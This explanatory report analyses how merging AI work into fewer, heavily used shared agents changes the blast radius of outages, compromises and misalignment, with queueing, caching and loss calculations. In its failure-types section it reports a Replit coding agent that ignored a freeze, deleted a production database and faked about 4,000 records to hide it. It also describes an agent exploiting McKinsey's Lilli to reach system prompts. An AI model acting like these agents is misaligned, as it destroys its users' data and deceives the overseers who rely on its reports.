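# How Consolidating Work into Fewer, Heavily Used AI Agents Changes What a Single Failure Can Damage

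## What is shared when AI work is consolidated

Consolidating AI work means moving tasks from many separate agents onto fewer, busier ones, or running the agents on fewer, shared components. A company might replace a thousand personal assistants, each idle for most of the day, with a few dozen agents that serve everybody. This is usually done to save money, but a single outage, break-in or badly behaved model may then damage more at once. Whether it does depends on which component fails, because separate assistants often already share components.

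### Models, agents, instances and fleets

Every AI agent runs on a model, a trained AI system that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Most of these models are what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning they can do many kinds of task in many settings. One model can therefore serve accountants, programmers and lawyers. Few companies train their own models. The rest pay a provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which trains the model or serves it to customers.

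A model by itself can only produce answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the two pieces of software that turn it into an agent. The harness runs the model in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. The scaffold connects the model to tools, files, memory and outside services. An agent also needs instructions that set its role, and it usually needs credentials, which are the passwords and access keys that let it into email, databases or payment systems.

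An operator can run many copies of the same agent, called instances. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it is working from at that moment. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying agents, one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. A fleet is a group of instances that an operator runs as one service for many users.

Researchers disagree about what counts as one instance of an AI system. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) ties an instance to a user and a history of interaction, such as one person's chat session with ChatGPT. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) ties it to a running copy of the software and model, together with its state, memory and history. For a personal assistant, the two definitions identify roughly the same thing. But if 25 people share one agent, the first definition counts at least 25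 instances, while the second may count one. The second is more useful for assessing damage because it tracks what the 25 people share. The second count can still change from minute to minute, because agents can create sub-agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses identifiers that could link a sub-agent's actions to the agent that created it.

### The layers of sharing

Two agents may have a single component in common, or nearly all of them. Six layers matter for how far a failure spreads.

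The lowest layer is cloud and chips, the data centres and processors on which everything else runs. Above it is the underlying model. Customers share its weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model behaves, and they usually share the running service as well. But two firms can share weights without sharing a service if each runs the same freely downloadable model on its own servers. A flaw in the weights then affects both firms, while a crash at one leaves the other working.

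The third layer is shared software and instructions. Many firms buy this layer from a supplier; Reid and colleagues mention Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents. An error in shared instructions reaches every instance that loads them, even where each user has a private assistant. The consulting firm McKinsey has such a layer in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes how an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli and within two hours could read and write its database. That access included the system prompts, the standing instructions that govern the AI.

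The next layers are credentials and tools, which determine what an agent can do, and memory, the stored notes, files and past conversations an instance draws on. The sixth layer is the people who supervise the agents. An employee who checks one assistant's work protects only that assistant, but if a team of three watches a whole fleet and falls behind, the whole fleet loses protection at once. Reid and colleagues warn that agents work at machine speed and can overwhelm oversight designed for a human pace.

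Consolidation can therefore mean merging instances, which pools credentials, memory and often supervision, or depending on one model, which pools the weights and usually the provider's service. A firm can do either without the other. For example, if a thousand employees each have a private assistant running on the same model, the assistants share weights but have separate credentials. *AI Identity* makes the same distinction when discussing security. It treats two deployments of the same weights as having one identity at the model level, even if they behave differently, and notes that a thief can take an agent's credentials without changing the model.

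Replacing the thousand assistants with forty shared agents therefore changes the access through which a flawed model acts, but not the number of people exposed to the flaw. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can repeat identically across every instance, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, reaches a related conclusion, treating the common model as an exposure that a fleet cannot reduce by adding more agents.

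Private assistants are not wholly separate at the upper layers either. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different people in one organisation may be connected through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Separate credentials limit what each assistant can do, but a bad entry in a shared document can still reach several of them.

### Outage, compromise and misalignment

In an outage, the service returns errors or nothing, and work stops. In a compromise, an outsider gains influence over an agent or its credentials and redirects the work. In misalignment, the agent itself uses the access its owners gave it to pursue something its users or developers did not intend. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit. It had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion.

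Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks by origin, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Trout and colleagues list security vulnerabilities and alignment failures, which correspond closely to compromise and misalignment. They also list "reliability failures", but these are mainly mistaken or inconsistent outputs rather than lost service. One of their examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. Such an error is not misalignment in the strict sense, since nothing suggests an aim behind it. The difference matters little to how failures spread, because an error that comes from the weights or the instructions reaches other instances by the same route as a bad aim.

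Trout and colleagues also list failures that emerge when large numbers of agents interact. These are probably a smaller concern inside most firms for now. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately build systems in which agents coordinate.

People usually notice an outage quickly because their work stops, but a compromised or misaligned agent may keep delivering work that looks normal. One kind of failure can also lead to another. For example, an operator who discovers a break-in may have to switch the agent off, causing an outage for everyone who relied on it.

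### Blast radius

Blast radius means everything one failure can damage before someone stops it. Its size depends on reach (how many people, records and systems the failed component touches), authority (what the component may do to each of them) and the time until someone stops it. An agent that can only read a million customer files has wide reach but little authority. Replit's agent needed to touch only one database to do damage, because it had the authority to delete it.

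An agent that 25 people keep busy takes many more actions in an hour than an assistant that one person uses now and then, so the same delay in noticing a fault allows more damage. But 25 people may notice the fault sooner than one would.

Nagaraj and Lee put blast radius into a formula that they adapt from bank lending. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the fraction it loses if the borrower defaults, times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent the formula becomes:

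expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

Blast radius here replaces the amount outstanding. The term is narrower than in everyday use because severity is a separate factor. The formula is useful because consolidation can push its factors in opposite directions. Forty agents may be easier for a firm to guard than a thousand, which lowers the probability of a break-in, but a successful break-in to any one of the forty exposes more.

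Nagaraj and Lee prove that if reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, neither detection nor an undo function can substitute for preventing it. For example, a published trade secret stays published however quickly someone notices.

### A firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm of 1,000 people can arrange the same AI work in three ways.

In arrangement A, each person has a personal assistant with its own credentials and memory, and all 1,000 assistants run on one model from one provider. In arrangement B, people share about forty agents that run on that same model. Each agent serves 25 people on average and holds pooled credentials, a single set of logins broad enough for everything those people ask of it. Arrangement C is like A, except that the firm spreads the assistants over several models and providers, for example four, with 250 people on each.

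| Layer | A: personal assistants, one model | B: about 40 shared agents, one model | C: personal assistants, several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chips | One provider's servers | One provider's servers | Several providers' servers, possibly in one cloud |
| Underlying model | One for 1,000 people | One for 1,000 people | One for every 250 people |
| Software and instructions | One product, with personal settings | One product, with about forty sets of instructions | One product per provider |
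| Credentials and tools | One set per person | One set per 25 people | One set per person |
| Memory | One store per person | One store per 25 people | One store per person |
| Supervision | Each person checks one assistant | A small team watches the fleet | Each person checks one assistant |

An intruder who takes over one instance gains one person's access in A or C, but access covering about 25 people's work in B. A flaw in the underlying model affects all 1,000 people in A and B. In C, it affects 250, provided the other three models do not have the same flaw.

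*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes single-model risk, where one widely adopted model fails, from multi-model risk, where several models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. Moving from A to C reduces the first risk but leaves the firm exposed to the second. It has no effect on pooled credentials, because A has none. A firm that wants shared agents and several models can combine B with C by running its forty agents on four models, though it would then have more systems to maintain.

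### How concentrated providers and clouds are

A firm that chooses C will have few suppliers to choose from. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture-capital firm's study of what companies spend on AI, gives the latest estimate of provider shares. Anthropic receives 55% of spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a company's own software calls a model, while OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier their shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, so their combined share rose from 88% to 95%. The frontier labs' share of all company spending on deploying generative AI rose from 50% to 69%.

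The study is based on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese business-news report on it. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. A rival investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, instead puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of company spending on models. That survey covered 100 executives at very large companies, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The a16z survey is also older and counts a different slice of spending, so the investors' interests may explain only part of the gap. The two surveys roughly agree on concentration. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take 53%, 18% and 18% of their 2026 spending, or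 89% in all.

Trout and colleagues, citing an earlier publication, write that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. That figure deserves less weight than one from a survey whose method is known.

The a16z survey also suggests that something like arrangement C already exists in many large companies. In the survey, 78% of firms used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. However, these percentages don't show whether firms could move a job from one provider to the other, which would protect them better than using the two for different jobs.

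Spending shares also overstate how much of the work runs on the leading providers' models. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models, which anyone can download and run, at 4% of spending and 19% of usage. Spending on open-source models is also concentrated in one family. 岳 reports that Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accounts for 61% of what US companies spend on them.

Suppliers rank differently in the software that runs agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main agent platform. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, although Anthropic leads in Menlo Ventures' figures for models. A company can thus depend on one supplier for its model and another for its agent platform, and an outage at either may stop its agents.

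Cloud shares have moved much less. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), citing the market researcher Synergy Research Group, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of company spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, in a market of $168 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave 29%, 20% and 13% for the same quarter a year earlier, when the market was $107 billion. The three companies' combined share fell from 63% to about 61%. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, so they are better evidence of concentration in the lowest layer generally than of concentration in AI work.

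Google is in the top three for models, agent platforms and clouds. If the firm in arrangement C gives 250 of its people assistants that run on Google's model and also rents servers for its other systems from Google, a failure at Google can affect both the assistants and those systems at once.

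## Why shared agents cost less, and where the saving runs out

A firm that merges its agents expects to save money because personal assistants sit idle most of the time, people need them at different times, and a busy agent costs little more to set up and supervise than an idle one. Each reason holds only up to a point, and the size of the saving depends mostly on whether the firm pays for its assistants while they are idle.

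### How idle personal assistants are

The best measurements of how busy agents are come from coding agents, which log every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. The agent was waiting for the human for 92.3% of the time that a session was open, while the model generated text for 3.3% and tools ran for 4.8%. But much of the idle time comes from a few sessions that people left open for days. With each pause capped at an hour, the agents were working for a little over a third of the time.

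Other records support this. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined about 35,000 sessions from one day of a commercial coding agent's use. In the median session, the agent was working 20% of the time, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

These figures cover only open sessions. An assistant is also idle between sessions, so it is busy for a smaller share of the working day. For the firm of 1,000 people, we assume each person keeps an agent busy for 3% of the working day, or about 15 minutes in eight hours. This is a guess for ordinary office work, and it is too low for a programmer who uses agents heavily.

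### How many shared agents the firm needs

If 1,000 people each use an agent 3% of the time, the average load, R, is 30 tasks at once. Thirty agents would not be enough, because the number of tasks varies and a queue would form whenever it rose above 30.

The size of the variation follows from basic statistics. Suppose people start tasks independently of one another. Each person is busy with probability 0.03, which contributes a variance of 0.03 × 0.97, or roughly 0.03. Independent variances add up, so the total variance is about 30 and the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5 tasks. A firm that wants a margin of z standard deviations therefore needs

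number of agents = R + z√R

With z = 2, that is 30 + 2 × 5.5, or 41 agents, each busy 73% of the time.

This is the square-root staffing rule, which planners also use for call centres. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) reviews the mathematics behind it, including an exact formula for the share of tasks that have to wait. With 41 agents the formula gives just under 4%. Those tasks wait for about one-eleventh of an average task's length, which would be about 23 seconds for the 4.3-minute average request in Zhu and colleagues' data.

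The firm can get most of this benefit without putting everyone into one pool. The table shows how many agents pools of different sizes need under the rule with z = 2, rounded up to whole agents.

| People per pool | Agents per pool | Agents in the firm | Time each agent is busy | Tasks that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 2 | 200 | 15% | 4% |
| 25 | 3 | 120 | 25% | 4% |
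| 100 | 7 | 70 | 43% | 4% |
| 250 | 13 | 52 | 58% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 41 | 73% | 4% |

Pools of ten people remove 800 of the 1,000 agents, but going from pools of 100 to a single pool removes only 29 more. The spare capacity a pool needs, as a fraction of its load, is z/√R, which falls quickly while the pool is small and slowly afterwards. *Sharing within limits* (2018) contains a related result for companies that lend each other servers: when a company has a large number of servers, N, sharing somewhat more than √N of them works about as well as sharing them all.

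The number of agents the firm needs depends heavily on the assumption that people keep them busy 3% of the time. At 8%, the firm would need 98 agents, and at 20% it would need 229.

The rule also applies only when any free agent can take the next task. If each agent in arrangement B could serve only its own 25 people, it would be busy 75% of the time, and three tasks in four would have to wait. To reduce the waiting, the firm could buy three agents for each group, 120 in all. It would be cheaper to let free agents take overflow from other groups, but each agent would then need access to more than 25 people's systems, at least while it did the overflow task.

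The simple model assumes that each person's demand is independent of everyone else's, which is a strong assumption because people in one firm share deadlines, meetings and office hours. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report that a growing number of studies of real service systems find that demand varies much more than the model implies, and they suggest replacing √R with the measured standard deviation of demand.

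Suppose everybody's use rises and falls together by about 20%, on top of the independent variation. The firm of 1,000 then needs 47 agents instead of 41, a small change. But a pool for 100,000 such people would need about 40% spare capacity, while the simple rule gives under 4%. A larger pool evens out only the independent variation, so beyond a certain size, adding people saves almost nothing.

### Batching and caching at the provider

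Providers pool work on a much larger scale than any single customer does. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory to produce each one. If the provider processes many requests together, the chips can read the weights once to produce a token for every request in the batch.

A server produces far more in total when many requests share it, though each user gets slower answers. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a technical report on running a large Chinese open model, found that one server produced 271 tokens a second for a single request. A set-up tuned for total output produced 4,670 tokens a second per server, about 17 times as much. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, which covers an older model, reports 74 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 a second,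 and up to 1,376 per chip in the configuration with the highest output.

Many large models also need unusually large batches. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, but different requests use different weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that such a model needs many more simultaneous users to reach the same economy of scale. The firm of 1,000 has too few, with only about 30 tasks running at once. If those tasks resemble the coding requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded, about 12 are using the model at any moment while the rest wait for tools. So even if the firm ran its own copy for all 1,000 people, it would probably pay more per token than a large provider does.

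Requests in a batch can also slow each other down. Chang and colleagues measured a short request that took 8 milliseconds per token when it ran alone and 14 milliseconds when it shared a batch with two very long requests.

The other large saving comes from caching. When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results that the provider can keep in memory. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses those results and charges less for that part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input costs about one-tenth of the standard price, and caching reduces delay by up to 80%.

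Caching matters most for agents because they resend their whole history to the model at every step. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median step involved about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. The cache supplied 95.7% of all input. Even at the reduced price, rereading old context made up 59.5% of the total cost. Output, which has the highest price per token, made up 11.2%.

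Some of this context is the same for many users, such as a company's standing instructions or a document everybody consults. *GraniKV* (2026), a paper on storing such text efficiently, cites commercial records in which 85% to 97% of the input tokens were shared. But people can share cached text without sharing an agent. A thousand personal assistants that start from the same instructions can use the same cached copy if the supplier's system allows it.

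The same goes for search results. In one day of records from a commercial search agent, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries recurred and accounted for 67.3% of all search calls. A shared cache could answer many of the repeats, regardless of how many agents sent them.

### What merging saves when the firm pays per token

The main objection to the efficiency argument is that a firm that buys model use by the token pays almost nothing while its assistants are idle. The provider owns the chips and gives the idle capacity to other customers, so most of the apparent saving from merging disappears. The 1,000 assistants in arrangement A and the 41 agents in arrangement B would send roughly the same requests to the same servers. At list prices, a request in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $1.01 on average, and a shared agent that did the same work with the same context would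 cost the same. Merging would cut the number of agents by 96% but barely change the token bill.

The objection depends on providers pooling their capacity, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that sends less urgent requests to servers with little traffic and uses traffic forecasts to move models between regions. Pooling works less well for models that few people use. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, studied about 1,000 rarely used model services that occupied about 4,000 chips. About 3,000 of the chips had no real traffic, and the operator kept them ready for later tests or for a return to an older version. On 1,100 chips that did have traffic, other work could have used at most about 38% of the time, assuming an inactive model could start within seconds. With a four-minute start, the figure falls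 below 8%.

So the objection is strong for a firm that uses a popular model through a large provider, but weaker for one that has reserved chips for its own modified model, since somebody has to pay for those chips even overnight.

A firm that pays per token still bears some smaller costs when agents sit idle. Many agents work in a sandbox, a separate computing environment that holds their files and running programs. Chang and colleagues found that sandboxes stayed allocated through long pauses, and in their controlled tests a single session used as much as 28 gigabytes of memory. But moving idle sessions to cheaper storage cut memory use by a factor of 4.6 without merging any agents.

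Cached context also expires. In the coding service that Chang and colleagues studied, it expired after five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost theirs at least once. They estimate that rebuilding it accounted for 31.5% of the total cost. A busy shared agent would keep common instructions and documents in the cache because somebody would always be using them, but the cached context for one person's conversation would still expire during a long break. The possible saving is therefore well below 31.5%.

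That leaves set-up, licences, common context and supervision. If each of the firm's 1,000 people spends five minutes a week maintaining an assistant, that takes 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. Shared agents could avoid much of that work, and a department would have to explain its procedures to an agent once instead of 25 times. But a central team could also save some of this time by maintaining one template for all the personal assistants. Licences become cheaper only if the seller charges per agent rather than per person. Supervision may be the largest item. A few specialists can watch 41 agents in less time than 1,000 people need to check their own assistants, but they'll usually know less about what each task was meant to achieve.

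### The cost of running full

Shared agents save money because they have less spare capacity, but this also makes tasks wait longer. For a single agent with random arrivals, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average task length, where u is utilisation. That is one task length at 50% utilisation, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. Waits are much shorter in large pools, but they still rise quickly as utilisation nears 100%. If the firm cut its 41 agents to 33, utilisation would rise from 73% to 91%, and the share of tasks that wait would rise from 4% to 49%. With 31 agents, 80% of tasks would wait, and those tasks would wait one task length on average.

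High utilisation also makes outages last longer in practice. Suppose the agents stop for a time T while people keep sending them work. Work arrives at a rate of u, as a fraction of full capacity, so the backlog reaches u × T. After the restart, new work still takes up u of the capacity and only 1 − u is free to clear the backlog. The time to clear it is therefore

T × u/(1 − u)

After an outage, agents at 50% utilisation take as long to clear the backlog as the outage lasted, and agents at 90% take nine times as long. For the firm's 41 agents, a two-hour outage leaves 60 agent-hours of work, which the 11 spare agents need about five and a half hours to clear. A personal assistant that is busy 3% of the time would catch up in less than four minutes after the same outage, but only if the provider could serve all the returning customers at once. Some people will give up and do the work themselves,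 which shortens the queue.

For agents, the formula can be far too optimistic. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran pairs of servers that received identical work at about 70% of capacity, except that one server in each pair also received a five-minute burst of extra work. In nine of the 12 pairs, only the server with the burst became slow, and it stayed slow until the test ended 70 minutes later, with more than 100 sessions unfinished. Both servers became slow in two pairs, and neither did in the remaining pair.

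Caching explains why the servers did not recover. When a server slows down, more sessions are open at once and their combined context no longer fits in memory. The server discards each session's cached text before the next step and has to read it all again, which slows it further. In the slow state, the cache supplied about 10% of input instead of 95%. New sessions then arrived almost three times as fast as the server could finish them, so the backlog could only grow. When Huang and Liu switched caching off and sent work that the slower server could handle, the backlog shrank after the burst.

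An outage can start the same process, because a restart empties the cache. When Huang and Liu emptied it without adding any work, one of five servers stayed slow. Admitting fewer new sessions helped only one of seven servers in this state recover, while pausing some of the sessions already under way helped all seven recover within six minutes. The tests used single servers and mostly artificial sessions, and a provider with spare servers might recover more easily.

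However, when a session moves to a spare server, less of its context can be reused from the cache. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's workplace products. In the Deep Research agent, the cache supplied 89% of the context when the next call went to the same copy of the service, but only 29% when it went to another copy in the same region. A provider therefore can't treat its servers as fully interchangeable.

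### Whether work is moving to shared agents

Work has moved onto shared platforms. Microsoft's workplace chat alone handled 13.2 million sessions in one day of July 2026, with about 349,000 live at the same time, according to Arya and colleagues. Some companies also run a platform for their own staff, such as McKinsey's Lilli. But each session on Microsoft's service belongs to one user and builds up its own context. Millions of people use the same software and servers there without sharing one busy agent with a common memory, so the service is closer to arrangement A than to B.

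The number of separate agents seems to be growing. An IBM article on "agent sprawl" quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. It also quotes a 2026 survey by the software company Salesforce, in which the average organisation used 12 or more agents and half of the agents worked in isolation. These figures are so far apart that Gartner and Salesforce are probably counting different things, perhaps running copies in one case and distinct products in the other. IBM sells software for managing agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But it plausibly attributes the sprawl to tools such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which let departments build agents without a programmer, so that different departments build similar ones.

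IBM's remedy is also a limited form of consolidation. It advises companies to use fewer platforms, keep a central register of agents and manage them from one place. A company could do all of that and still have thousands of agents, each with its own credentials.

None of these surveys counts companies that have replaced personal assistants with a few shared agents, so they can't show how common arrangement B is. It will probably spread slowly among firms that pay per token, because they save little by merging assistants. It may also appear without anyone planning it. An agent that a finance department builds for its 25 employees already has the access of a shared agent, and IBM found that only 18% of organisations keep a complete, current list of their agents.

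## How merging changes expected loss and worst-case loss

A firm that merges its assistants may save little on model use, so the decision often depends on how merging changes its losses. Merging can leave the average yearly loss unchanged while making the worst years far worse. It can also lower both the average loss and the losses in the worst years, if the shared system fails much less often than the assistants it replaces.

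### What makes up expected harm

A firm can influence all three factors in Nagaraj and Lee's expected-harm formula. The views they express are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

The probability depends on how many steps an agent takes before somebody reviews its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and the agent takes T steps, then

probability of a harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

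With h at 0.4%, 12 steps give a 4.7% chance of at least one harmful action, and 24 steps give 9.2%. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the probability grows faster than proportionally with T, but their formula gives slightly less than double for twice the steps.)

Severity is the size of the harm times the fraction the firm can't recover. To recover anything, the firm must detect the harm in time and then repair it. If it detects 90% of harm in time and repairs 90% of what it detects, it recovers 81%.

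Blast radius includes permissions the agent holds but rarely uses. This matters for arrangement B, where an agent may be working for one person while holding logins for 25.

The three factors tend to rise together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence and looks for unused permissions. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises the chance of harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Under the formula, expected harm over 12 steps is about 240 times that of an ordinary session.

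A firm that estimates each factor's average separately and multiplies the averages will therefore underestimate its expected loss. In the simulation, attacks hit 3% of sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's inputs for illustration, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

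### The same average with a much worse worst case

Suppose a firm has 1,000 separate AI tools, each with a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10,000. Suppose also that the tools fail independently, though copies of the same model may not. On average, ten tools fail each year, costing the firm $100,000. If the firm merges them into one system with a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10 million, the average yearly loss is still $100,000.

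The standard deviation measures how far a typical year's loss is from the average. It is $10,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $31,000, for the separate tools and $10 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $995,000, for the merged system.

The table adds the case of forty shared agents, as in arrangement B, each with a 1% chance of losing $250,000. It also gives the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

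| | 1,000 separate tools | 40 shared agents | One merged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $10,000 | $250,000 | $10 million |
| Average yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation | $31,000 | $157,000 | $995,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | $190,000 | $710,000 | $10 million |
| Years with no loss at all | Almost none | 67% | 99% |

A firm with $1 million in reserve could cover its losses in practically any year with separate tools. With the merged system, it would run out of money about once a century. Yet the merged system has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, so a manager who judges by recent experience would probably think it safer.

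A lower failure rate reduces the expected shortfall too. The formula Nagaraj and Lee derive for a shock that hits a whole fleet also applies to the merged system. If the yearly probability of failure p is 1% or less, the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years is the full loss times p/0.01. At p = 0.1%, the expected shortfall is $1 million. To match the expected shortfall of the separate tools, the merged system would have to be about 52 times less likely to fail than each of them. Its average loss would then be about $1,900 a year, although a failure would still cost $10 million.

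### When damage grows faster than the share of work hit

If damage is proportional to the share of work hit, an owner who cares only about the average loss is indifferent between merged and separate agents. Most firms also care about the worst case, since a large loss can bankrupt them. Merging also raises the average loss if hitting twice as much work does more than twice the damage.

Suppose damage grows with the square of the share of work hit, and losing all of it costs $10 million. A failure of ten tools out of 1,000 then costs $10 million × (0.01)², or $1,000. Allowing for variation from year to year, the separate tools have an average yearly loss of about $1,100, while the merged system still has one of $100,000. To break even, the merged system must therefore be about 91 times less likely to fail, or fail about once in 9,100 years. For n separate tools that each fail with probability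 p, the ratio is

break-even ratio = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If damage grows with the share of work to the power 1.5, the merged system needs to be only about 10 times less likely to fail. With a power of 3, it needs to be about 7,700 times less likely. Partial merging requires a much smaller reduction in the chance of failure. Under the square rule, each of the forty shared agents would have to be about 2.6 times less likely to fail than a separate tool.

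*The Evolution of Decentralized ICT Networks* (2019) restates a related result by the risk theorist Nassim Taleb. When harm grows faster than in proportion to the size of an error, concentration raises the average harm as well as its spread. For example, if harm grows as error size to the power of 1.5, ten separate errors do about a third of the damage of one error ten times their size.

When damage grows faster than the share of work affected, the most common reason is probably that every fallback is lost at once. If ten of the firm's 1,000 assistants stop, their owners can borrow a colleague's, because the others are idle most of the time, but if all 1,000 stop, there are none to borrow. ESRB (2025), a report by the EU's financial-stability board, lists lack of substitutability among the five usual sources of systemic risk in finance.

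A backup plan can create the same problem if everyone uses the same backup. Gupta (2026), in *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI*, models financial institutions that take advice from different AI services and measures risk by the square of the resulting price movements. In one case, eight services have equal shares and independent errors, and four stop. If the institutions spread the displaced work evenly over the remaining four, risk doubles. If they send it all to one of the four, risk rises 3.5-fold, even though every institution still has a working service.

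In financial markets, too, damage may grow roughly with the square of the amount traded. If a price rises in proportion to the number of shares someone buys, buying twice as many doubles the extra cost per share and so quadruples the total extra cost. In August 2012, a faulty order router at the US stockbroker Knight Capital traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that the router's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million and no longer had enough capital to meet the regulator's requirements. It had lost nearly $7.5 million through another software error in October 2011 and responded with only narrow fixes.

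Damage can also accelerate when the people who repair it run out of time. Nagaraj and Lee assume this in their model, where risk grows faster than the number of agents once oversight reaches its capacity.

Many other losses, such as refunds and hours of rework, grow roughly in proportion to the size of the failure. Some grow more slowly. If all 1,000 tools hold the same trade secret, the first leak does nearly all the damage, and merging the tools leaves fewer places it can leak from. An investigation also has a fixed cost, which the firm pays once for one large failure but ten times for ten small ones. For losses like these, a merged system can be the better choice even if it fails more often than each separate tool.

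### How heavy use changes the damage

The calculations so far give each failure a fixed cost. In practice, a faulty agent often keeps working until someone stops it, so the damage also depends on how busy it is:

actions before the stop = actions needed to notice the fault + actions per hour × hours to react

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in an hour of continuous work. A personal assistant that is busy 3% of the time takes three actions per working hour, and a shared agent that is busy 73% of the time takes 73. Suppose people notice a certain fault after 500 actions.

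| | Personal assistant | Shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 167 working hours, about a month | 7 working hours |
| Actions before the stop, 1 hour to react | 503 | 573 |
| Actions before the stop, 8 hours to react | 524 | 1,084 |
| Actions before the stop, 40 hours to react | 620 | 3,420 |

Heavy use therefore does little harm if the firm reacts within an hour, and it reveals the fault weeks earlier. But if the firm takes a working week to react, the shared agent takes more than five times as many actions as the personal one.

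The shared agent's advantage in noticing faults is largest for rare ones. If a fault has probability p per action, the chance that it appears at least once in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The shared agent performs that many in about ten weeks, and the personal assistant in about five years.

Testing before deployment can replace some of this experience. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each of a small set of requests was to produce a dangerous answer, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But a forecast doesn't show what the rare behaviour will look like. *PosteriorBench*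 (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of such behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tried beat a simple baseline, which has to sample the model until the behaviour appears before it can train on the examples.

A fault can also appear many times without anyone seeing the pattern. The 1,000 personal assistants take about 3,000 actions an hour between them, as do the 41 shared agents. If all the agents in either group had the same fault, a firm that collected every report would notice it equally soon in either case. But if each owner has to discover the fault alone, the assistants take about 500,000 actions before the last one is stopped, allowing an hour to react. The shared agents take about 23,000 if each agent's users also have to discover it alone. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the same problem among companies that buy an agent from one vendor. A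 fault reaches all of them, but no customer can see what happens at the others, and the vendor has no obligation to tell them.

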